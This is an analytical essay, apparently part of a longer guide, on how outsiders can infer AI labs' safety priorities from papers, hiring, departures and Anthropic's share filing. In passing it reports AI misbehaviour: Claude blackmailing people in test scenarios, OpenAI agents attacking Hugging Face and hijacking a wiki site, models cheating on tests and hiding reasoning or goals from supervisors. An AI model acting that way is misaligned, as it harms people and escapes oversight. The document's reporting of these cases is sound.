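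The estimate also depends on the starting probability that a lab is doing the work, which an analyst can base on what the lab would gain from it. Delaney and colleagues tried to adjust for unpublished research this way, by asking how far each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They found few or no papers, and little prospect of stronger incentives, for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. If weak incentives lower the starting probability to 20 percent, a year without papers at q = 30 percent lowers it further, to 15 percent. Weak incentives don't rule out such work, however, and Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of a model organism.

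An analyst also needs to allow for delay. If a project takes eight months and permission to publish takes another six, nothing will be public in the first year, even at a lab that publishes everything. The analyst should therefore measure how long a lab has gone without publishing on a project from the date a paper could first have appeared.

### Why a lab might hold safety work back

Using the model requires real publication rates, but the available evidence is mostly about motives or comes from staff accounts. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that draws on conversations with current and former lab employees, suggests studying publication rates in future work. It expresses confidence that the leading labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. It coins the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial gain,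 but says more ordinary reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work.

The most obvious motive for withholding safety research is commercial. If a lab finds a way to stop its models from cheating on programming tests, its coding product improves, and publishing the method would improve its rivals' products as well. A lab may also withhold research so that it can sell itself to corporate customers as the only safe choice, or in the hope of being ahead when regulations tighten. The post compares this with the self-driving car industry, where people interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025 described safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage. But safety knowledge is worth more to those companies than to a chatbot company, because they have to show that a car is safe before they can put it on the road.

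One commenter on the post doubted that this motive applies to the most extreme risks. The commenter would pay for a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes, but would not choose a vendor for posing less risk of catastrophe, since a catastrophe would affect everyone, whichever product they had bought. If most customers think this way, labs have a commercial reason to withhold techniques for everyday reliability and less reason to withhold research on catastrophic risk. But the two kinds of research overlap. For example, a model that uses computing power without permission wastes its owner's money, and this behavior may also be a sign of something worse.

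Another commenter said that scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge, also makes models more capable, and that labs probably don't want to publish it by default. Delaney and colleagues count such research under human feedback, already their largest category. If the commenter is right, the labs may put even more of their effort into that category than the papers suggest.

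Security is a better reason for labs to hold back research. A detailed account of how to break a released model's safeguards helps attackers immediately. A stranger worry is that future models will learn to misbehave by training on papers about misbehaving models, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment." Later models might also learn from a paper on models that hide their reasoning that researchers read their supposedly private notes. Turner doubts that withholding opinions about such misbehavior would make much difference among the trillions of words in the training data.

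Legal risk is harder to document. An early measurement that hints at a danger could be cited in a lawsuit years later, even if the researchers had good reason to think it meant little. The forum post describes a related risk to reputation. If a lab discovers a safety technique but finds it too expensive to use, publishing it would invite people to ask why the lab's own products lack it.

Writing up results is also a lot of work. Much safety engineering consists of small improvements to known methods, which may matter a great deal in total but don't make an impressive paper. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the company values putting safety measures into products much more than writing papers about them. Such work would be missing from the public record even if nobody wanted to hide it.

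### Why a lab might publish anyway

Labs also have strong reasons to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a better reputation for safety to attract talented staff and customers more easily. An accident at one company could also turn the public against AI in general, which gives each lab a reason to let its rivals use its safety methods.

Restricting publication may make it harder for a lab to recruit. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on DeepMind's research and engineering staff. The lab hired about twelve for every one who left in early 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think that tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But current and former staff also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the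 appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can't tell from the figures how much the publication rules contributed.

Good papers improve a lab's reputation, which is also why labs are accused of safetywashing. In the model, this accusation implies that publication rates are highest for work that makes the lab look responsible. A safetywashing lab would publish attractive interpretability results and hold back evidence that its own products are dangerous.

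Anthropic's reports that Claude would blackmail people or alert the authorities in some test scenarios don't fit that pattern. One commenter on the forum post regretted that news articles had vilified Claude, because the commenter believed Anthropic was the only company openly publishing such research. Another thought Anthropic had presented the reporting of users as a desirable feature, but a third quoted the system card's description of such behavior as one of the "more concerning extremes." A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to publish these findings, though frightening results can also advertise a powerful model.

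A stronger version of the charge doesn't require the lab to be dishonest about which papers it publishes, since even candid papers can attract recruits to a harmful company. Whether the company is harmful depends on what the rest of it does, so no number of safety papers could refute the charge.

Labs can share safety information privately through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. One commenter noted that some industry bodies are powerful while others are just publicity, and wanted to know the forum's budget and number of full-time staff before judging it. If the forum works well, rival labs may know far more about one another's safety research than the public does.

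### Restrictions at Google DeepMind

The best-documented change in a lab's publication policy is DeepMind's. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

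According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said that under these restrictions DeepMind held back both work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. An analyst therefore can't assume that DeepMind would publish every comparison that favors Google.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field, which is compatible with the embargo. The newspaper's report was about generative AI in general, not safety. However, Finke, who measured the labs' safety shares, knows safety researchers at DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get permission to publish.

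Even if a lab eventually publishes everything, a delay can look like a change of priorities. Suppose a lab finishes two papers a month and begins to hold half of them for six months. It will publish 18 papers in the first year instead of 24, then return to 24 a year. An analyst would see output fall by a quarter and then recover, although the research had not changed. DeepMind's list of papers on extreme risks shrank from 11 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, and a delay could easily account for a difference that small.

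### Differences between subjects at OpenAI

Accounts from OpenAI suggest that its publication rate varies a lot by subject. According to Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, the engineer Calvin French-Owen spent just over a year at the company while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. On leaving, French-Owen wrote that many people there worked on safety, and that they focused more on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons than on theoretical ones such as power-seeking AI. French-Owen added that most of the work was unpublished.

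Gao agreed that much of the practical work stays internal, but said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Gao thinks OpenAI does little of this research. If both accounts are right, extreme risks make up a larger share of OpenAI's published safety work than of its safety work as a whole. Suppose OpenAI puts 80 percent of its effort into practical risks and publishes 20 percent of that work, and puts the other 20 percent into extreme risks and publishes 80 percent of that. Each would then make up half of the published work.

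Other staff have had more trouble publishing on extreme risks than Gao has. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao conceded that some colleagues had probably been less lucky and that an average employee might feel more pressure. If only 40 percent of the work on extreme risks is published, it would make up a third of the published work in the example, still more than its true share of a fifth.

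Complaints about OpenAI's review of sensitive findings go back to at least 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI readiness team, left later that year, Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to face problems over research they wanted to publish. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, seems to have had an easier time. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a former employee said the team had mostly been free to publish.

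A dispute over economic research followed in late 2025. Gizmodo, summarizing a report in WIRED, wrote that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, whose parting message to colleagues said in effect that the economic research team had become the company's advocacy arm. Economics isn't safety research in the narrow sense, but a former policy researcher at OpenAI described a similar filter, telling the post's writer that publishing on a problem had become much harder for anyone who couldn't also offer a solution.

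These accounts come from a few people, several of whom had left unhappy. But they all suggest that OpenAI is more likely to publish a method that works than evidence of a problem it hasn't solved, so a lack of papers about a problem is poor evidence that nobody at OpenAI is worried about it.

### Anthropic's looser rules

Anthropic's staff describe fewer obstacles. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the same writer that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher said that people there were "generally very free to publish things," but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

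If effort is the main constraint, Anthropic's publication rates probably vary less by subject than OpenAI's do, and its papers are a better guide to its priorities. The evidence for this is two anonymous employees' accounts of their own employer. Another reason for caution is that, around the start of 2025, Stein-Perlman judged that both Anthropic and DeepMind published surprisingly little for the number of safety researchers they employed. That suggests a low overall publication rate, though this wouldn't distort each subject's share of the published papers if the rate were the same for every subject.

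### Restrictions on staff and outside evaluators in 2026

Outsiders learn about publication rates mainly from people with inside knowledge, so anything that discourages those people from talking makes the rates harder to estimate. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (November 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report on DeepMind contracts that forbid staff to disparage the company. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and one employee thought it was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it doesn't hold people to the clause once they leave and that recent recruits have signed different contracts, but researchers want it to change the older contracts too.

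OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers that autumn may have had a similar effect. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, allegedly by sharing it with an outside AI safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers denied this in an open letter and said the way OpenAI talked about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, current staff now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

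Labs have also tried to influence what independent evaluators publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report that both companies were still seeking strict editorial restrictions in early October, after publicly supporting the evaluators' independence. Anthropic said the evaluators it already works with control their own conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, and said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators state publicly when it has made substantial changes.

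One completed investigation gives an idea of how much such a review changes. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they revised its structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented. They also said the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from exclusions they had marked, so readers can rely on its findings more than on its tone.

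### Whether successful work surfaces eventually

Finke and a critic of Finke's figures for DeepMind disagreed about whether outsiders can learn a lab's priorities from public material. The critic thought that only internal data would show the most important number, the share of a lab's work on frontier language models that goes into safety. Finke, who has never worked at a lab, had expected at least the successful results to be published after six months or so.

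The selection model supports the critic on this number. Suppose a lab puts 10 percent of its effort into safety and publishes half of that work, and puts the other 90 percent into capabilities and publishes 2 percent of that work. Safety would then make up 74 percent of its published work. If the lab published 5 percent of its capabilities work instead, the figure would be 53 percent. Both figures are far above the true 10 percent, and they depend heavily on the small publication rate for capabilities, which no outsider can observe.

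Finke's expectation is more useful for finding out whether a lab works on a particular safety problem. DeepMind's reported embargo delays papers only by months. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and a former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. The critic also granted that many labs are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work. If a lab solved a safety problem two years ago, there is a fair chance that some trace of it is public by now.

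Labs are less likely to disclose failures and embarrassments. A lab may spend a year on an approach that doesn't work and never write it up, although the attempt would reveal as much about its strategy as a success. Outsiders may learn of problems only by finding them themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but did not disclose it until independent researchers did. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

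A paper is much better evidence that a safety program exists than of how large it is. To estimate the program's size, an analyst needs evidence that doesn't depend on decisions to publish, such as how many people the lab is hiring to do the work.

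## Reading job advertisements, teams, budgets and departures

Suppose a lab decides in January to study whether its AI agents would sabotage their own supervision. In February it advertises for two researchers, and by summer the new hires are listed on a team page and requesting computing power. The first paper might appear a year later, or never, so an analyst who reads only the papers will learn of the project late, if at all, and won't learn how many people it employed.

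Job advertisements can show what a lab intends to work on before it has results. Team pages and author lists show whom it has assigned to the work. Budgets and computing power show how much priority the lab gives the work, because researchers without computing power can't run large experiments. Departures can reveal disagreements that a lab would not publish. A lab still chooses what to say in most of this material, but for different reasons than in its papers.

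### A procedure for job advertisements

Labs usually take a job advertisement down once they have filled or canceled the post, so an analyst should start by saving dated copies of every listing at regular intervals and recording when each one first and last appeared. Stein-Perlman noticed that OpenAI's pages for its Preparedness team and its former Superalignment team had both begun redirecting to other pages. The Internet Archive had copies from June 2024, but an analyst can't count on it to have a copy of every listing.

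The next step is to sort the advertisements by the work they describe, not by job title. It helps to ask what the new employee would produce in a year. If the answer is a better filter for credit card fraud, the job is product work, even if the title is "Safety Engineer."

The analyst then compares the safety jobs with all of the lab's openings, because ten safety jobs are a larger share of hiring at a lab with 50 openings than at one with 500. Counting the advertisements that appeared over several months is better than counting those open on a single day, because jobs that are hard to fill stay open longer. Suppose a lab advertises one safety job and nine others every month, and safety jobs take six months to fill while the others take two. On any given day, 6 safety jobs and 18 others will be open, so safety will seem to make up 25 percent of the lab's hiring instead of 10 percent.

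The last step is to check after a year or so whether the lab filled the posts and what the new staff produced. New names on papers and in system cards are the easiest sign to find.

The table applies this procedure to two invented labs. Between January and March 2025, Lab A advertised 80 posts and Lab B advertised 30. The table lists every post with a title or duties that suggest safety work.

| Lab | Title | Work described | Dates open | Safety work? | What an outsider could see in March 2026 |
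|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alignment Research Scientist | Train the chatbot on customer ratings so that people use it more | January 2025, still open | No | No identifiable hire |
| A | Interpretability Engineer | Trace deceptive answers to parts of the model | February to May 2025 | Yes | A new author on two papers |
| A | Safety Engineer | Detect stolen credit cards and fake accounts | January to April 2025 | No | A new fraud filter |
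| A | Responsible AI Manager | Answer corporate customers' questions about policies | March to May 2025 | No | A new name on a sales page |
| B | Alignment Researcher | Test whether models hide their goals from supervisors | March to April 2025 | Yes | No hire, and no papers |
| B | Infrastructure Engineer | Build sealed environments for testing agents | February to June 2025 | Yes | A new test environment in a system card |
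| B | Data Engineer | Remove weapons research from training data | January to March 2025 | Yes | A paper on filtering data |

Judged by title, four of Lab A's 80 advertised jobs (5 percent) and one of Lab B's 30 (3 percent) are safety jobs. Judged by the work described, Lab A has one (1 percent) and Lab B has three (10 percent). A year later, one of Lab A's safety jobs and two of Lab B's have led to visible work. Lab B still has the larger share, but the numbers are so small that misclassifying one job could change its share by 3 percentage points.

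Lab A's advertisement for an alignment scientist could lead a reader to overestimate the lab's safety hiring in two common ways. It has been open for more than a year, so the lab may be using it to collect applications without having a particular job to fill. The lab may also have chosen the title to attract applicants who care about safety. Searching titles for "safety" or "alignment" can lead a reader to underestimate safety hiring, and would have missed both Lab B's infrastructure post and its data post.

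An accurate advertisement can still mislead if the job later changes. A lab may hire ten people for long-term safety research and then have them spend 60 percent of their time testing products before launch, leaving the equivalent of four full-time researchers for the advertised work. Product testing is often safety work too, but it answers different questions from long-term research.

Hiring figures also show additions to a lab's safety staff rather than its total size. If 50 of a lab's 1,000 employees work on safety and 20 of its next 200 recruits do, safety's share of the staff rises only from 5 percent to 5.8 percent, assuming nobody leaves. If 20 safety staff leave in the same period, the recruits have only replaced them.

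### Who is on the team

Published staff figures are often too coarse to show how many people work on safety. Zeki's 2026 data on hiring and departures at Google DeepMind cover research and engineering staff as a whole. Z.ai's figure of more than ten full-time staff is specific to safety, but the company supplied it.

Author lists allow a rough estimate of the size of a lab's safety staff, by a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose 40 people at a lab sign its safety papers in the first half of a year and 50 in the second half, and 25 names appear in both groups. Half of the second group was also in the first, so the first group probably contained about half of the people who could have appeared, which puts the total at around 80. The estimate will be too low if some staff rarely publish, and it leaves out those who never do. It will be too high if many people joined or left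 during the year.

Team pages are more direct evidence but can be out of date, and a page that disappears doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Suppose a lab closes a safety team of 20, and 8 of its members leave or change subjects while the other 12 continue the same research in other departments. To notice that the work continues, an analyst needs an old list of members and has to check what each of them did next.

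A reorganization may matter even if everyone keeps the same work, because a researcher who used to report to a head of safety may now report to a product manager with a launch date to meet. Papers published over the following year can show whether the research topics have changed, but not who approved the work.

### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

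Coxon said that the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the labs, not that it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such AI, and left the industry altogether.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal post that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the company was doing what it could, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clear it would find one.

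Hubinger's reply is more useful for reconstructing Anthropic's strategy than Coxon's resignation. Coxon helped to build models and could observe the race directly, but Hubinger runs the research that is supposed to make those models safe and had good reasons to defend it. If Hubinger is right, Anthropic doesn't have a complete method for aligning superintelligence, so an outsider who pieces one together from its papers has not reconstructed the company's actual strategy. The reply leaves open how well Anthropic can align its current models.

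David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on October 3. He headed the safety systems transparency team, and OpenAI was reshuffling its safety staff at the time, according to *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a summary of other media reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches.

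In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and blamed OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule, saying the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay as describing OpenAI's method, which the company calls iterative deployment, as "trial and error." Robinson argued that looking for problems and then improving the safeguards guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. One of Robinson's examples was the attack on Hugging Face.

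OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't contradict Robinson, who had said OpenAI improves its safeguards after finding problems. They disagree about whether that is good enough when a single failure could do great damage. The News International also reported that OpenAI was pausing training at the time, which suggests the company can slow down. But a lab that works by trial and error might also pause after a failure, so we would learn more if OpenAI delayed a launch before anything had gone wrong.

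Robinson's complaint also shows a limit of reading safety frameworks. A company can follow every written rule and still give its staff too little time to investigate a strange test result. Robinson, who wrote the launch reports, was well placed to see this, but an outsider who read only the rules would miss it.

An analyst should treat Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers as separate events until there is evidence that they were part of the same dispute. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, its source for the story, reported no connection between them.

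### Why some people speak and others don't

People who leave in protest have more reason to explain themselves than people who stay or who leave for a better salary. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 safety staff think the lab is reckless, and in one year 10 of them leave, along with 10 of the other 80. If five of the critics who left speak publicly and only one of the others who left does, readers will hear from five critics and one defender, even though 80 of the original 100 staff did not think the lab was reckless.

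Contracts and money, however, discourage criticism. Former staff may have signed confidentiality terms or a promise not to disparage the company, like the one in DeepMind's older contracts. They may also own shares that would lose value if their criticism hurt the company. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives an expected value of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic when it goes public, so even a tiny holding could be worth a lot. If these pressures silenced four of the five critics in the example, readers would hear from one critic and one defender, and the lab would seem much more harmonious than it was.

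The number of public resignations is a poor way to compare labs, because a lab with few critics may have contented staff or strict contracts. An analyst can learn more from specific claims that others can check, and from whether colleagues who stayed dispute them. It also helps to record when the events described took place, since someone who waits to speak until a contract expires or their shares are sold may be describing a lab that has since changed.

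### What Anthropic's share filing adds

A company that wants to sell shares has to disclose figures it would never put in a research paper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, helps show which other expenses compete with the company's safety work. Anthropic's largest expense is computing, and a series of articles based mostly on the filing shows how fast that expense has grown.

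| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | About $7.3 billion | 160% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion | Just under 60% |

Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives the revenue and cost ratios for 2023 and 2025, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026. The latest cost figure is from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, and the latest revenue figure is from Mowshowitz.

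Totals like these can't show how much computing power goes to safety. If safety research used 1 percent of the latest quarter's computing, its computing would cost up to $100 million, and at 10 percent, up to $1 billion. An outsider would see the same total either way. Nor does a rising total show that safety research is getting more computing power, because serving customers or training new models may be using all of the increase.

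The filing also indicates roughly how many people the company employs. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's total revenue in that period was about $35 billion, which implies between 5,000 and 5,500 employees. An analyst who counted 250 safety researchers from team pages and author lists would estimate that they make up about 5 percent of the staff.

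Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of its plans than its past spending is. Tully finds seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70 percent ($441 billion) whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at about $800 billion. Deals that Anthropic can cancel are weaker evidence. Fried reports that it may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either company can end that arrangement with 90 days' notice.

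These commitments would make a long pause expensive. According to Huxiu, the computing deals run for eight to ten years. If Anthropic paid the fixed $441 billion evenly over nine years, it would owe about $49 billion a year. Its latest quarterly revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year, so if a pause halved its sales, revenue would no longer cover those payments. But the $131 billion it has on hand would cover them for more than two and a half years, so it could afford a short pause. It could also use the computing capacity for safety experiments or to run models it has already released.

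Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to develop better AI, and notes that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anyone reconstructing Anthropic's safety strategy therefore has to explain how the company would keep that process safe. According to Huxiu, the risk section of the company's filing also lists the process, under the name "recursive self-improvement," as a danger.

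People who agree about what a lab spends can still disagree about its motive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed the company's computing deals, its chip design team, and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research as signs that it was not putting safety first. Amodei called these ordinary business and argued that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively if it is at the frontier. On that theory, spending on more powerful models is part of the safety strategy. A company that only wanted to win would buy the same computing power, so the purchases don't show which motive Anthropic has.

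The sacrifices Anthropic has made are more informative. Amodei's list of them includes strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures on the list came at a substantial cost, but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons.

*Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis ChatGPT wrote of the company's filing, describes another possible sacrifice. Anthropic reportedly delayed pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. An analyst should check this claim against the filing itself. A month is a long time in this industry, but a thief could also sell or copy the product, so a company that cared only about profit might have waited too.

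Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. At the expected valuation, those shares would be worth $90 billion to $100 billion, about ten times what the company spent on computing in the third quarter. The gift is a large sacrifice for the other shareholders, but an analyst can't count it as part of the safety budget because public benefit is a much broader purpose than AI safety.

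## Writing a reconstruction that can be tested, and how earlier ones fared

Anthropic's spending is consistent with both a company that stays at the frontier to make AI safer and one that only wants to win. An analyst can make most evidence about a lab fit either story after the fact. To find out which is right, the analyst has to write both down in advance, in enough detail that later events could contradict one of them.

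### From premises to a forecast

For example, two accounts from early 2023 described Anthropic's ambitions differently. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reported that the company wanted to be one of the "top players," with models about as advanced as those of OpenAI and DeepMind. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front without leading, so that its research stayed relevant but did not speed up the race. The table shows the first four steps of a reconstruction for each account, labeled "competitor" and "follower" respectively. The probabilities are illustrative, because nobody recorded any at the time.

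| Step | Competitor account | Follower account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the lab's premises | Safety research needs frontier models, and leading is worth the risk of a faster race | Safety research needs frontier models, but leading would speed up the race too much |
| 2. Derive the research and decisions they imply | Raise money, build products, release the best model once it passes its tests | Raise money, build products, hold back any model that beats everything on the market |
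| 3. Write down what the plan rules out | Shelving a finished, tested model only because it would take the lead | Releasing a model that Anthropic itself presents as better than its rivals' |
| 4. Attach a date and a probability | 70% chance of such a release by March 2025 | 10% chance of such a release by March 2025 |

The fifth step is to set a rival reconstruction beside the first, as the table does. The sixth is to name an observation that would distinguish them, in this case Anthropic releasing a model that it presents as the best available. Anthropic did this in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. An analyst who had considered the two accounts equally likely would now favor the competitor account by 7 to 1 (70 divided by 10).

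With more forecasts, the analyst can also compare the accounts by their Brier scores. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The competitor account scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the follower account scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, so a reconstruction with a higher average score than that is worse than having no reconstruction.

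The release doesn't prove that the employee misdescribed the company in 2023, since Anthropic may have intended to stay behind and then changed its mind. But dated forecasts at least let an analyst tell when an account stopped being accurate.

The first step is easy to get wrong, because a premise in a reconstruction is a claim about what the lab believes. If a reconstruction correctly says that Anthropic expects a safety method to work, it is still right if the method fails. Each added premise also lowers the chance that the whole list is right. If an analyst is 90 percent sure of each of seven premises and the uncertainties are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent.

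People inside a lab sometimes put a number on a premise of its strategy. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a forum post from early 2025, describes a conversation with the Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds about whether aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. They agreed that a 15 percent chance of needing such a pause would matter a great deal to the company's strategy, but Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5 percent, and later at 2 to 5 percent. Readers therefore know roughly how much one employee's estimate would have to rise before the strategy came into question.

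The third step works only if the plan rules out something the lab might be tempted to do. Good places to look are decisions where safety and revenue conflict, such as whether to launch a profitable product before a check is complete. It also helps to settle in advance who decides whether the event has happened. People could disagree about whether a lab "releases a frontier model", but anyone can look up whether it "announces that its model beats its rivals on most benchmarks".

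### Seven premises from early 2023

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* is a careful example of the first step. It draws on several of Anthropic's papers and on conversations with people inside and outside the company, and lists seven premises under which Anthropic's strategy would make sense. Anthropic published its own account, *Core views on AI safety*, shortly afterwards, on March 8, 2023. The table compares the premises with that account and with later evidence.

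| Premise | Anthropic's text of March 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No clearly better route to alignment avoids the largest models | Agrees, and calls research on frontier models necessary | Anthropic still builds frontier models |
| 2. Nobody understands deep learning well, so experiments are the best source of information | Agrees | Anthropic's safety papers are still mostly experimental |
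| 3. AGI will probably grow out of current deep learning | Agrees in substance | Frontier models are still deep learning systems |
| 4. Behavior seen in current models will matter in far more advanced ones | Agrees in part, but expects some dangers to appear only in advanced systems | Unsettled |
| 5. Progress on safety can outweigh the harm of speeding up AI | Acknowledges a "difficult trade-off" and gives no estimate | Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic |
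| 6. Anthropic will accept losses for safety and resist its investors | Mentions governance and hiring, but makes no case | Some real sacrifices, alongside very large commercial commitments |
| 7. Anthropic will change course if the strategy stops making sense | Promises flexible research plans, and an alarm if safety proves unsolvable | Untested, and more expensive than in 2023 |

The reconstruction did best on the first three premises. An outsider could have inferred most of these from Anthropic's papers, which reported experiments on large language models and used methods that seemed to work only with large models, such as training a model on another model's feedback. The official text confirmed this and added that Anthropic thought its most serious safety concerns might arise only in systems near human level, that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and that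 convincing evidence of danger would have to come from large models.

The last two premises could only come from insiders, because you can't tell from a research paper whether a company will stand up to its investors. Staff told the writer that the founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI and that few of them had since left the company. They said the company screened recruits for taking AI risk seriously and took employees' doubts about releases and papers seriously. They also said headcount had grown eightfold in two years, much more slowly than in OpenAI's early days, when they put growth at eightfold a year.

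Some of this was accurate but incomplete. A commenter objected that Dario Amodei, one of the founders described as a former head of safety, had also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another commenter checked and found that both were true. Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, then directed its research until he left at the end of 2020. A reader who knew only about the safety role would have been too confident in premise 6.

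The claim about employees' doubts was hard to test even from inside Anthropic. When a commenter asked what happened in practice, the writer replied that the team had sometimes delayed a decision until it had dealt with people's concerns, but that it was hard to tell whether this changed the final decision. They added that people who choose to work there already tend to accept the company's strategy, so nobody had yet seen how it would respond if its staff argued against building more capable models.

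One insider claim amounted to a forecast. Staff said the company planned a structure to keep its mission ahead of profit, and later in 2023 it announced that a trust with no financial stake would eventually choose a majority of the board. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders are still in control, so the trust has not yet had to overrule them.

Premise 7 requires that Anthropic could still drop out of the group of leading companies, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic has accepted some costly delays, which suggests that it can give up revenue. Since 2023, however, it has taken on $441 billion in fixed computing bills, and dropping out would now mean breaking or reselling those contracts. This leaves Anthropic less room to abandon its strategy than the startup the writer was considering joining had.

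### What the official text added

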